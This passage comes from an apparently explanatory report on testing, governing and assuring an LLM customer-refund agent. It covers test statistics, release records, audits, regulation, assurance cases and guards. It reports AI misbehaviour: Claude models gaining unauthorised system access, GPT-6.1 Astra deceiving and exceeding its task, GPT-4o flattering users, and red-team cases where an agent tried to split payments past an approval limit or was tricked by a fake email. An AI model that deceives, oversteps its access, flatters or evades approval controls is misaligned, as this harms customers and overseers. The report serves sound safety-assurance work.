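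The every-change plan would not reliably catch that harmful change either. Comparing 200 runs of each version detects a fall from 90% to 85% only about 45% of the time. The team can detect small falls more reliably by pooling results from several sets. Four nights provide 800 runs, enough to detect a fall of this size nine times in ten if the baseline also has 800 runs and nothing else changes the rate. The every-change plan collects 800 runs in two days.

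At a 5% false-alarm rate, 60 comparisons a month produce about three false alarms, and 30 produce one or two. If an engineer spends two hours on each false alarm, that time may cost more than the runs that triggered it.

Nightly runs take place even when the team has changed nothing, so they can reveal that the provider has updated the model. Under the every-change plan, a model that got worse on Friday evening might not be tested until someone edited the code on Monday.

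The weekly simulations leave the largest gap in both plans. About 14 changes accumulate between sets, and a failure between the two agents can go unnoticed for a week. Finding the responsible change by testing halfway points could take four more sets, or $6,000, as much as the month's planned simulations. The team should read the failed traces first, since they may identify the cause without more simulations. By the rule of three, even a set of 300 simulations with no failures can miss a failure that occurs less than once in 100.

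A mixed plan is better than either. The team keeps the nightly runs and adds a set before release for any change to a prompt, a tool's description or the model. If 12 of the 60 changes are of this kind, the extra sets cost $1,200 and the total is $10,500. Sequential testing could reduce the cost of each extra set from $100 to an average of $27 (54 runs at $0.50 each).

These prices leave out the LLM judge and the time people spend reading transcripts, checking the judge and updating the test requests. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which judging with a top reasoning model cost nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations. At that price, scoring 200 runs three times each would add about $47 to a $100 set. The team also needs some requests that it does not look at while improving the agent. If it tunes the prompt against the same 200 requests every night, the score will rise faster than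 the agent's performance with real customers.

### What to rerun after a change

Badagi and colleagues recommend that every change to code, prompt or model trigger an evaluation. The evaluation can differ each time, and the team can begin by asking whether the change affects anything the model reads.

Software can cheaply answer most of that question by replaying recorded conversations through the old and new harness and comparing the prompts, tool descriptions and model settings that each would send. If these are identical, exact tests can cover most of the risk, and the nightly run can cover the rest. If they differ, the team needs live runs, even if the engineer thinks of the change as ordinary code. The recorded conversations must be varied enough to reveal such differences. For example, the Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning would have shown up only in a conversation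 with a break of more than an hour.

| Change | Before merging | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Code that leaves the model's input the same | All exact tests and replays | Nothing extra, since the nightly run follows |
| Code that alters the model's input, such as shortening old conversations | The same, plus evaluations of the affected components | 200 whole tasks, including long conversations |
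| Prompt | Exact checks of the text, and that prompt's own evaluation | 200 whole tasks, plus simulations if the prompt controls handoffs between agents |
| Tool code | Contract tests, and real calls to a test account | Whole tasks that use the tool |
| Tool description, or a new tool | Evaluation of tool choice for all tools, and attempts at forbidden actions | 200 whole tasks, plus simulations if both agents can use the tool |
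| Model | All component evaluations, with new recordings and updated mocks | 200 whole tasks on each model, plus simulations |

A new tool description requires evaluating all the tools, because it can affect when the model chooses the others. If the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit, the agent may start to offer credit to customers who are owed cash, even though nobody has changed the refund tool.

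After a code change, permission tests need to be rerun on more than the changed file. Dai and colleagues recommend defining controls by the action they protect rather than the route an agent takes to it. If two agents can pay customers, a change to either agent's payment code should trigger the approval tests for both.

The team should avoid changing the model and the prompt in the same release. If the success rate falls, the team will not know which change to reverse, and the only problem may be that the prompt was written for the old model. When both have to change together, the team can run both prompts on both models to find out whether the new model is worse with both prompts or only one. This takes four sets and costs $400.

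A model change is the most expensive entry in the table. At the example's prices, it costs $1,705, made up of $5 for component evaluations, $200 for running whole tasks on both models and $1,500 for simulations. The team should keep that sum in reserve, because providers update and retire models on their own schedules.

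## Deciding who may release the system and on what record

Suppose the provider retires the refund agent's model, and the team tests a replacement that handles 180 of 200 requests correctly. Somebody still has to decide whether the new version may deal with customers, and that decision belongs to the governance layer. Published assurance models differ on where this layer belongs, but its work has a natural order, from naming an owner for each risk to reopening the decision when something changes.

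### From naming an owner to reopening the decision

Each risk needs one owner, who decides how much of it the organisation will accept and answers for the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a responsibility matrix for this purpose, which shows how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities take part in each stage of a system's life, from defining its purpose to monitoring it. Filling in such a matrix can expose a stage that nobody covers, or one where several owners each assume that another is checking it.

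The owner sets a threshold before anyone runs the tests, and decides what will happen if the agent misses it.

| Risk | Owner | Threshold | If the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund above $200 without approval | Head of payments | None in any test or run | Refuse release |
| A wrong refund or a wrong refusal | Head of customer service | Whole 95% interval at or above 85% | Refuse release, or give the agent only the kinds of request it handles well |
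| A false statement about customers' legal rights | The shop's lawyer | None in 300 requests on the subject | Send such questions to an employee |

None of these people builds the agent, so none has to choose between applying the threshold and meeting their own deadline. The replacement model succeeded in 180 of 200 runs, which just meets the second threshold.

An owner may have a good reason to change a threshold later, but the record should include the date and the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. With a dated list, readers can check whether a threshold changed before or after the result came in.

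A threshold is also of little use if people cannot tell when a system has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already. A warning that depends on such a close judgement may come late, so the threshold's owner should also choose who decides whether a system has crossed it when the evidence is unclear.

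Next, the team links every result to the exact system that produced it. An entry for the refund agent might look like this:

```
release        31, approved 12 May by the head of operations
model          the provider's exact version, not its general name
prompt         version 14
harness        version 208
tools          order lookup 3.2, payments 5.0
settings       approval limit $200, retry limit 3
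policy search  index built 1 May
evaluation     request set 6, judge version 4, rubric version 9
results        180 of 200 correct; all exact tests passed
conditions     none
```

The exact model version matters because a provider may switch a general model name to a newer model. The versions of the request set, judge and rubric matter because a more lenient judge can raise the score of an unchanged agent.

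Software can enforce much of this record. Before a release, it compares the model, prompt, tools and settings about to go live with the approved entry, and blocks the release if any of them differs. Running the same comparison every night on the live system would catch the employee who raised the approval limit to $2,000 for a holiday sale.

The approver then accepts the release, accepts it with conditions or refuses it, and writes down why. A condition might limit the agent to refunds below $50 for the first month. The approver needs the authority to refuse even when the launch date is public, and should record any threshold they waive. A long run of approvals without conditions may mean that the releases were good or that the approvers did not read the results.

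The decision should reopen when any recorded item changes, when an incident occurs or when monitoring contradicts the test results. It should also expire after a fixed time, in case none of these triggers works. Staff should be able to return to an earlier approved version without asking anyone, because waiting for approval is most harmful during an incident.

Governance also includes deciding how widely to search after an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this quick search missed a set of transcripts, which the company identified in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts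 contained a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The refund agent's team should likewise search for the cause of a failure as well as its symptom. If an amount written as text gets past the approval rule once, the team should check every past payment, not only the large ones, for amounts in that form.

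### Evidence of process and evidence of behaviour

A release file contains two kinds of evidence. Process evidence shows who did a check, how independent they were and what they could see. Behavioural evidence shows what the system did.

| Subject | Evidence of process | Evidence of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Two outside testers spent five days on release 31 with a customer's access | A fake email from a manager won an improper refund in 14 of 50 attempts before the repair and none of 50 after it |
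| Approval limit | An engineer who did not write the rule reviewed the code | A request for $200.01 led to no payment |
| Human approval | Employees reviewed all 120 large refunds in May | Employees stopped 17 of 20 deliberately wrong refunds that testers mixed into their queue |

The last row shows that people's work also needs both kinds of evidence, because a log of 120 reviews would look the same if employees had clicked "approve" without reading.

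Interpreting the results requires evidence of process. For example, no successes in 50 attempts puts the success rate of that one attack below about 6% only if the testers tried it properly on the version about to go live. But a team can complete every step and still have an unsafe system. Suppose the shop's file names an owner for each risk and includes thresholds set in advance, a judge's verdicts on 200 runs and a signed approval. The judge passed 182 runs, or 91%, which clears the 85% threshold. If this judge also passes 60% of bad runs, as in the earlier example, the agent's true success rate may be only 80%, with one customer in five getting the wrong result. The file is complete and accurate but doesn't show this problem, because the form required a judge but not the judge's error rates.

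A control can also be missing from a live system long after the paperwork lists it as present. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. As a result, the company retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A daily test request that a working classifier must block can reveal such a gap much sooner than a document review.

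In other cases, the system is probably safe but the file doesn't show it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

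Kim and colleagues assess both process and outcomes because either alone gives an incomplete picture of quality. They do not try to prove that a better process leads to a better system, which they say would need long studies across many fields. Until somebody does those studies, a good process score cannot replace a missing behavioural result.

### Internal audit and outside assurance

The people who run a release process are badly placed to judge whether it works. An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board, so the managers it examines do not control its findings. In their December 2025 proposal for such teams, Gomez and colleagues rate model, system and governance audits, explaining each rating, and also rate a combination of all three.

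| Audit | Cost | Delay to releases | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High: needs scarce specialists and repeated tests | High: can directly hold up a release | Fast: attacks and models keep changing |
| System | Medium: ordinary IT and security auditors have many of the skills | Medium: touches critical infrastructure but usually not the release process | Medium: logging and access controls change more slowly |
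| Governance | Low: can use established methods | Low: adds procedures and reports | Slowly: decision rights seldom change |
| All three | High: needs several kinds of expertise | Medium: the company can spread out the work | Slowly: controls at one level can make up for a decline at another |

The last rating depends on the levels failing independently. If one manager chooses the model tests, runs the monitoring and writes the reports to the board, a risk that manager overlooks could weaken all three.

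Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Staff auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. They divide the information auditors might see into four kinds: structural, such as policies; procedural, such as control designs; operational, such as incident records and interviews; and technical, such as logs and code. Policies and control designs can show that a rule exists, but auditors usually need operational and technical information to find out whether it works.

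Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss about three releases between visits. Releases can be much more frequent. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two more GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. An annual audit therefore suits the release process, while checks of individual models have to keep pace with releases.

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed their framework for assessors from outside the organisation and tried it in practice. They borrow accounting's distinction between an audit, which checks whether records are accurate, and assurance, which also examines how people produced them. As well as the responsibility matrix, the framework has an interview guide for each stakeholder group, a "maturity matrix" for scoring process and outcomes against good practice, and a template for a report with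 recommendations.

The researchers applied the framework to a tool that labels business documents in a large private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The framework was usable in both organisations and identified problems specific to each system. The researchers describe the early evidence as positive. The trials also showed that assessors need flexibility in how they apply the framework, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

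This evidence is modest. The framework's designers ran both pilots, so another assessor might find the framework harder to use. The researchers define effectiveness as a causal link between using an approach and achieving the desired result, such as finding faults. Two pilots without a comparison group cannot establish that link, because a good ad hoc review might have found the same problems. The researchers call for larger and longer studies.

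A shop can use these ideas without an audit department. Once a quarter, someone from the accounts team could pick five past releases and try to reconstruct each decision from the record alone. They could also ask an engineer to attempt an unapproved change to the limit in a test copy. If the change goes through, the approval process has failed a behavioural test, even if its records are in order.

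### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions.

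OpenAI gave up a model with clear commercial value. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. That strength would have made the faults more serious, since a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

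In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts. This time, it stopped a release that already had a planned date because of evidence about behaviour. Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI's process has improved in general, but they show the difference between collecting a warning and blocking a release because of it.

Refusing to release a model leaves open who may use it inside the company, so the release record should cover internal use as a separate decision, with its own owner and limits on what the model can reach. Jain said that development must be safe whether a model is in the company or with users. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assurance mostly does not cover the internal use of unreleased models. The refund agent's team faces a small version of this problem if it rejects a version but leaves it connected to the real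 payment service for further experiments.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outsider would need the threshold and both models' results on the same tests to judge whether the model had improved or the company had relaxed its standard. A company can publish those figures while keeping dangerous details private.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in February. To support this rating, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that nobody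 had detected.

METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

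How long a low risk rating remains valid depends on the reason for it. If the model is considered safe because it cannot carry out a harmful plan, the next, more capable model needs a new argument, whereas some of an argument based on reliable monitoring may still hold after an upgrade. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. On METR's reading, that error would be especially damaging because limited capability is the main reason the risk is low. A release decision based on limited capability should therefore be reopened for every more capable model, even if nobody has reported an incident.

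METR described the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The terms of METR's access to Anthropic changed considerably over the autumn. METR (2026) gives the terms for its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives those for a much deeper study.

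| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview, and access to the model for 10 working days | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| October: misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; it redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after feedback |
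| November: automated research | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November, METR saw far more evidence but could show readers less of what had persuaded it. It could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can tell where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

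Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest but not the social ties.

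METR's criticisms of two Anthropic reports are some evidence that it can disagree in public, but it has no authority to stop a release. The terms of such a review should therefore state what happens after a negative finding. For example, they could require the board to reply in writing before the company proceeds.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too broad and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to produce and publish much more concrete evidence, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. The November redactions show how hard this will be when the most informative evidence is also commercially valuable.

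### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties for AI systems cover only those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. They must also run a quality-management system that covers record-keeping, the responsibilities of managers and staff, monitoring after release, and testing before, during and after development. A substantial change to a system can require a new compliance assessment.

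These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must evaluate them, including by trying to break them, and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Gomez and colleagues point to its eighth commitment, under which signatories make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that they manage serious risks adequately. Under the code, each company can decide whether an internal audit team should do this work.

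ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. An outside body can certify that a company meets them. The certificate is evidence about the company's processes, since the standard sets no minimum success rate for a refund agent or any other product.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is about testing. Part 2, a 2025 technical specification, explains how to apply the general international standards for software testing to AI systems, and other parts cover subjects such as verification and red teaming. The starter kit that Singapore's IMDA published in January 2026 is voluntary too.

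| Rule or standard | Binding? | Unit and integration layers | Behavioural layer | Governance layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from the postponed dates | Testing during development, with no set division between parts and whole | Tests before release against thresholds set in advance | Quality management, documentation, monitoring and accountability |
| EU AI Act, highest-risk general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | No specific software tests | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Risk management and incident reports |
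| EU code of practice | Only on companies that choose to sign | No specific software tests | Detailed commitments on evaluating models | Board-level responsibility for assurance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Controls that the organisation chooses | Monitoring and measurement that the organisation defines | Roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | No | Methods for planning and designing tests | Methods for testing AI systems, including red teaming | Test records that reviewers can use |
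| Singapore's starter kit | No | Not its main subject | Test sets, thresholds, checks on LLM judges and red teaming | Decisions about acceptable results before testing |

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding between two companies, for instance if a large retailer accepts only suppliers with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Public pledges are weaker. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge does not give an evaluator the legal power to block a release.

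The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU Act, so most of the duties in the table would not bind the shop. If the shop served customers in the EU, it would still have to tell them they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious. Ordinary consumer and data-protection law would also apply, and wrongly refusing a refund could break it whatever testing standard the shop had followed.

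## Combining the evidence into a release decision

Suppose the file for the refund agent's next release shows that all the exact tests passed, the agent handled 182 of 200 whole tasks correctly, and one tester got a refund by faking a manager's email. The approver needs a rule for turning these results into a decision, and different rules can lead to different decisions. The team could require a pass at every layer, combine the results into a weighted score, or write an argument that links the results to a claim about the system.

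### Gates and weighted scores

With gates in sequence, a version has to meet each layer's threshold before moving to the next. One failure stops the release, however good the other results are. Software can enforce this rule, which leaves little room for argument just before a launch. The rule depends on the team choosing sensible thresholds and covering each serious failure with at least one gate.

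False alarms add up across gates, as they do across repeated statistical comparisons. If ten gates each independently stop 5% of good versions by mistake, about 40% of good versions will fail at least one. Staff may then start rerunning a failed gate until it passes. Gates also produce only a pass or a fail, so a version that barely clears four thresholds gets the same result as one that clears them easily, although four narrow passes should worry the approver.

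A weighted score keeps that information. The team gives each quality a weight, multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the products. But a gain in one quality can then make up for a loss in another, as in this invented comparison of two versions of the refund agent:

| Quality | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 40% | 90 | 94 |
| Clear explanations | 20% | 80 | 92 |
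| Speed and cost | 15% | 80 | 90 |
| Runs with no unapproved payment above $200 | 25% | 100 | 98 |
| **Weighted score** | | **89** | **94** |

Version B scores higher, although it paid out more than $200 without approval in 4 of 200 runs. At 10,000 requests a month, that rate would mean about 200 such payments a month. Raising the weight of the last row is not a practical fix, because version A would come out ahead only if that row carried about 79% of the total weight, and the score would then reflect little else.

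Badagi and colleagues therefore recommend weighted scores for overall quality and mandatory gates for failures that are never acceptable. In financial services, for example, they would make factual correctness and safety mandatory and treat style as secondary. Under this rule, version B fails despite its score of 94. This approach protects only against failures on the mandatory list, because the weighted score can still hide others.

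### An assurance case for the refund agent

An assurance case has to explain why good results on these particular tests should mean that the system is safe to use, which gates and scores do not do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe its three ingredients as claims, evidence and argument. Each step of the argument supports a claim with smaller claims or evidence, and the steps lead up to one main claim.

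For the refund agent, the main claim might be: "For the next six months, the agent will not pay out more than $200 on any order without an employee's approval." A short case for it could look like this, with invented results:

| Part of the case | Content | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Unit evidence | The approval rule passes its exact tests, including $200.01, a forged approval and an amount written as text | The rule gives the right answer |
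| Integration evidence | Two chats about one order, opened at the same moment, cannot pay more than $200 between them from a test account | All conversations use the same rule and the same running total |
| Behavioural evidence | In 300 runs on different refunds above $200, the agent tried to split 11 payments, and the harness held every one that would have passed the limit | The agent found no way around the rule |
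| Governance evidence | Only the head of payments can change the limit, and software compares the live setting with the approved one every night | The rule that the team tested stays in force |
| Assumption | The refund tool is the agent's only way to give customers money | Without this, the agent could avoid the rule altogether |
| Unresolved doubt | Employees approve large refunds after reading a summary that the agent wrote | A fake email that misled the agent could mislead the employee too |

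Writing down the assumption lets the team see when to reopen the case. If an engineer adds a tool for issuing store credit, the assumption becomes false even though every test still passes.

The doubt is whether employee approval is an effective check. The main claim could be true even if employees approve refunds that they would refuse if they read the customer's own messages. No gate would have stopped the release for this reason, because every result was good. The team could show employees the original messages, then add some deliberately wrong refunds to their queue to see whether they catch them. Until the team does this, the release approver has to decide whether to accept the doubt, and may limit the release.

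Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge an assurance case, and say a strong one should be indefeasible, meaning no credible doubt could overturn it. The refund agent's case does not yet meet that standard. An assurance case also takes skilled people time to write, and those people may want the release to go ahead. The main advantage of an assurance case is that an outsider can point to the weak step, as METR did when it accepted a conclusion in one of Anthropic's risk reports but not the evidence offered for it.

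### Checks outside the AI component

Most of the assurance in this case comes from the approval rule, which contains no AI. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems should generally be built this way. Their argument starts from the limits of testing. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about even. Airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

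Aircraft makers can meet the standard because their engineers also understand the design. If they are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of roughly 10n more failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such prior confidence infeasible for machine-learning components because their inner workings are too opaque. They conclude that the safety of the whole system should depend on the AI as little as possible.

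Their solution is a *guard*, a simpler component outside the AI that checks its actions and steps in when one is unsafe. The guard has to handle only the situations that arise, not every possible situation, as a proof about the AI would. In one of their examples, an AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. Conventional navigation software can detect when the aircraft is about to leave that area and can then take over the controls, so engineers can assure that the aircraft stays inside without understanding the AI.

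Guards are much harder to build when they need AI to perceive the world. A self-driving car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians. If it gets them from the car's main perception system, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. Similarly, the refund agent's guard cannot use ordinary code to check whether the damage in a photograph of a cracked kettle is real. It can still limit the loss, for example by stopping all automatic refunds once the day's total reaches three times the normal amount.

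Nuclear power stations show how imperfect layers can help. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it goes outside them. Only the shutdown system guarantees safety, but the limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Similarly, a second AI model that screened refund requests for fraud would reduce the number of bad requests that reach the approval rule, but the shop should not rely on it for the guarantee.

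This approach assumes that engineers can define the unsafe outcome, and that the guard can observe every action that might cause it and take a safe action instead. Holding a refund is safe, but emergency braking on a busy road may not be. Guards have a long record in industries such as nuclear power, mostly with conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby offer designs and arguments for using guards with AI, but no trials. They accept that testing could be enough when the stakes are modest, provided that testers choose cases at random from real use and score them correctly. Typical AI benchmarks do not meet those conditions.

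### Carrying safety properties through development

A guard works while the system is running. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Zhao proposed a way to carry safety evidence through the earlier steps. Every dataset, model or tool gets machine-readable records called *formal safety assertions*. Each record names and describes a property, and gives the measure, the result, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. It also contains a code calculated from the exact file tested, so nobody can attach the result to a different version by mistake.

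Rules then determine what happens to these assertions as developers change and combine the parts. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents, 95% of which are accurate. Developers add 2,000 documents from a source that is only 80% accurate. The software calculates the accuracy of the combined set without anyone checking it again:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

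Some yes-or-no assertions about a dataset have to become measured rates for the model trained on it. For example, a dataset either contains personal information or does not, but a model may memorise some of its training data, so the model is assessed on how well it resists attempts to work out what that data contained. Other rules make one assertion depend on another. A score for the document search counts only if a separate assertion confirms that the search model's training finished properly.

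The assertions form a network that serves as an assurance case. An automatic gate compares them with the organisation's policy before release, and monitoring adds more after release. In the example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the software does both.

The proposal assumes that developers know how properties combine, which is often the hardest part. The 92% is correct as an average, but customers who ask about the new material will rely on documents that are 80% accurate. Zhao also suggests using the lower of two models' robustness scores, 0.6 rather than 0.8, as a cautious estimate for the two models voting together. But if a correct answer needs both models to be right, the true figure could be as low as 0.4, because the two models may fail on different inputs.

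To save time, the software rechecks only the parts that depend on a change. It would keep using an old result unless someone recorded the less obvious dependencies, such as how a new tool's description affects the choice of other tools.

Zhao built a prototype and worked through one example, this chatbot, which the paper describes as illustrative. The example shows that software can carry assertions forward and enforce a policy, but not that teams using it release safer systems. Zhao also says the method works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For matters of judgement, such as an ethical review, the paper suggests adding a condition that software cannot meet by itself, such as an expert's signed approval.

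### What several layers miss together

People often justify layers by multiplying their miss rates. If three layers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss:

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

Independence is a strong assumption, because some faults are hard for every layer. Suppose 10% of faults are hard, and each layer misses 90% of those and about 12.2% of the rest. Each layer still misses 20% overall (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122 ≈ 0.2). If the misses are independent within each group, the three layers together miss:

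0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.122³ ≈ 0.075, or 7.5%

That is more than nine times as many, although a report listing each layer's miss rate would look exactly the same.

| Out of 1,000 faults | Number | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard faults | 100 | 90 | 73 |
| Other faults | 900 | 110 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 75 |

Nearly all the faults that escape are hard ones, so a fourth layer of the same kind would only reduce the number of escaped faults from 75 to about 66. A layer that caught half the hard faults and none of the others would reduce it to about 38. By itself that layer would miss 95% of all faults, so a team that judged layers by their individual scores would probably reject it.

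Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplicative argument simplistic. They agree that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but say that nobody can feasibly prove that the components fail independently. Hard cases also don't seem to become rarer as developers deal with more of them. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this.

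A team can at least look for signs that its layers fail together by planting, say, 200 faults and recording which layers catch each one. If three layers each miss 40 and their misses are independent, only one or two faults should escape all three, compared with about 15 in the example with hard faults. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

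Layers often fail together because they share something that the team could change.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat several of the refund agent's layers | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Component evaluations and whole-task runs both use requests from the past three months, when nobody returned a gift | Someone who has not seen the set writes new requests |
| Judge model | One model scores single prompts, whole tasks and live conversations, and passes polite but wrong refusals every time | Code checks the payment records, and people label a sample |
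| Mistaken requirement | The written rule counts the 30-day return period from purchase, when the shop promises 30 days from delivery | Someone compares the rule with what the shop tells customers |

A mistaken requirement is the most damaging of these, because better testing enforces the mistake more reliably. The programmer's exact test, the judge's rubric and the auditor's checklist would all pass an agent that wrongly refuses a customer on day 31.

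### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, is a well-documented case of good scores outweighing a vague warning. OpenAI says its pre-release review had several parts. Fixed sets of questions tested abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat quality and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by users' ratings, preferences and habits.

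| Check | Result | Ability to detect flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | Generally good | Too narrow and shallow to catch it |
| Safety evaluations | No failure reported | Aimed mostly at other harms |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Lacked detailed enough measures of it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Picked up a problem without naming it |

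OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly flag it, partly because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI has since written that the launch "was the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures.

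A count of the results would have favoured the launch three to one, even though none of the three favourable checks was good at detecting sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. If an assurance case had included a claim for each rule in the Model Spec, the claim about sycophancy would have had no proper evidence, and a reviewer might have noticed the gap.

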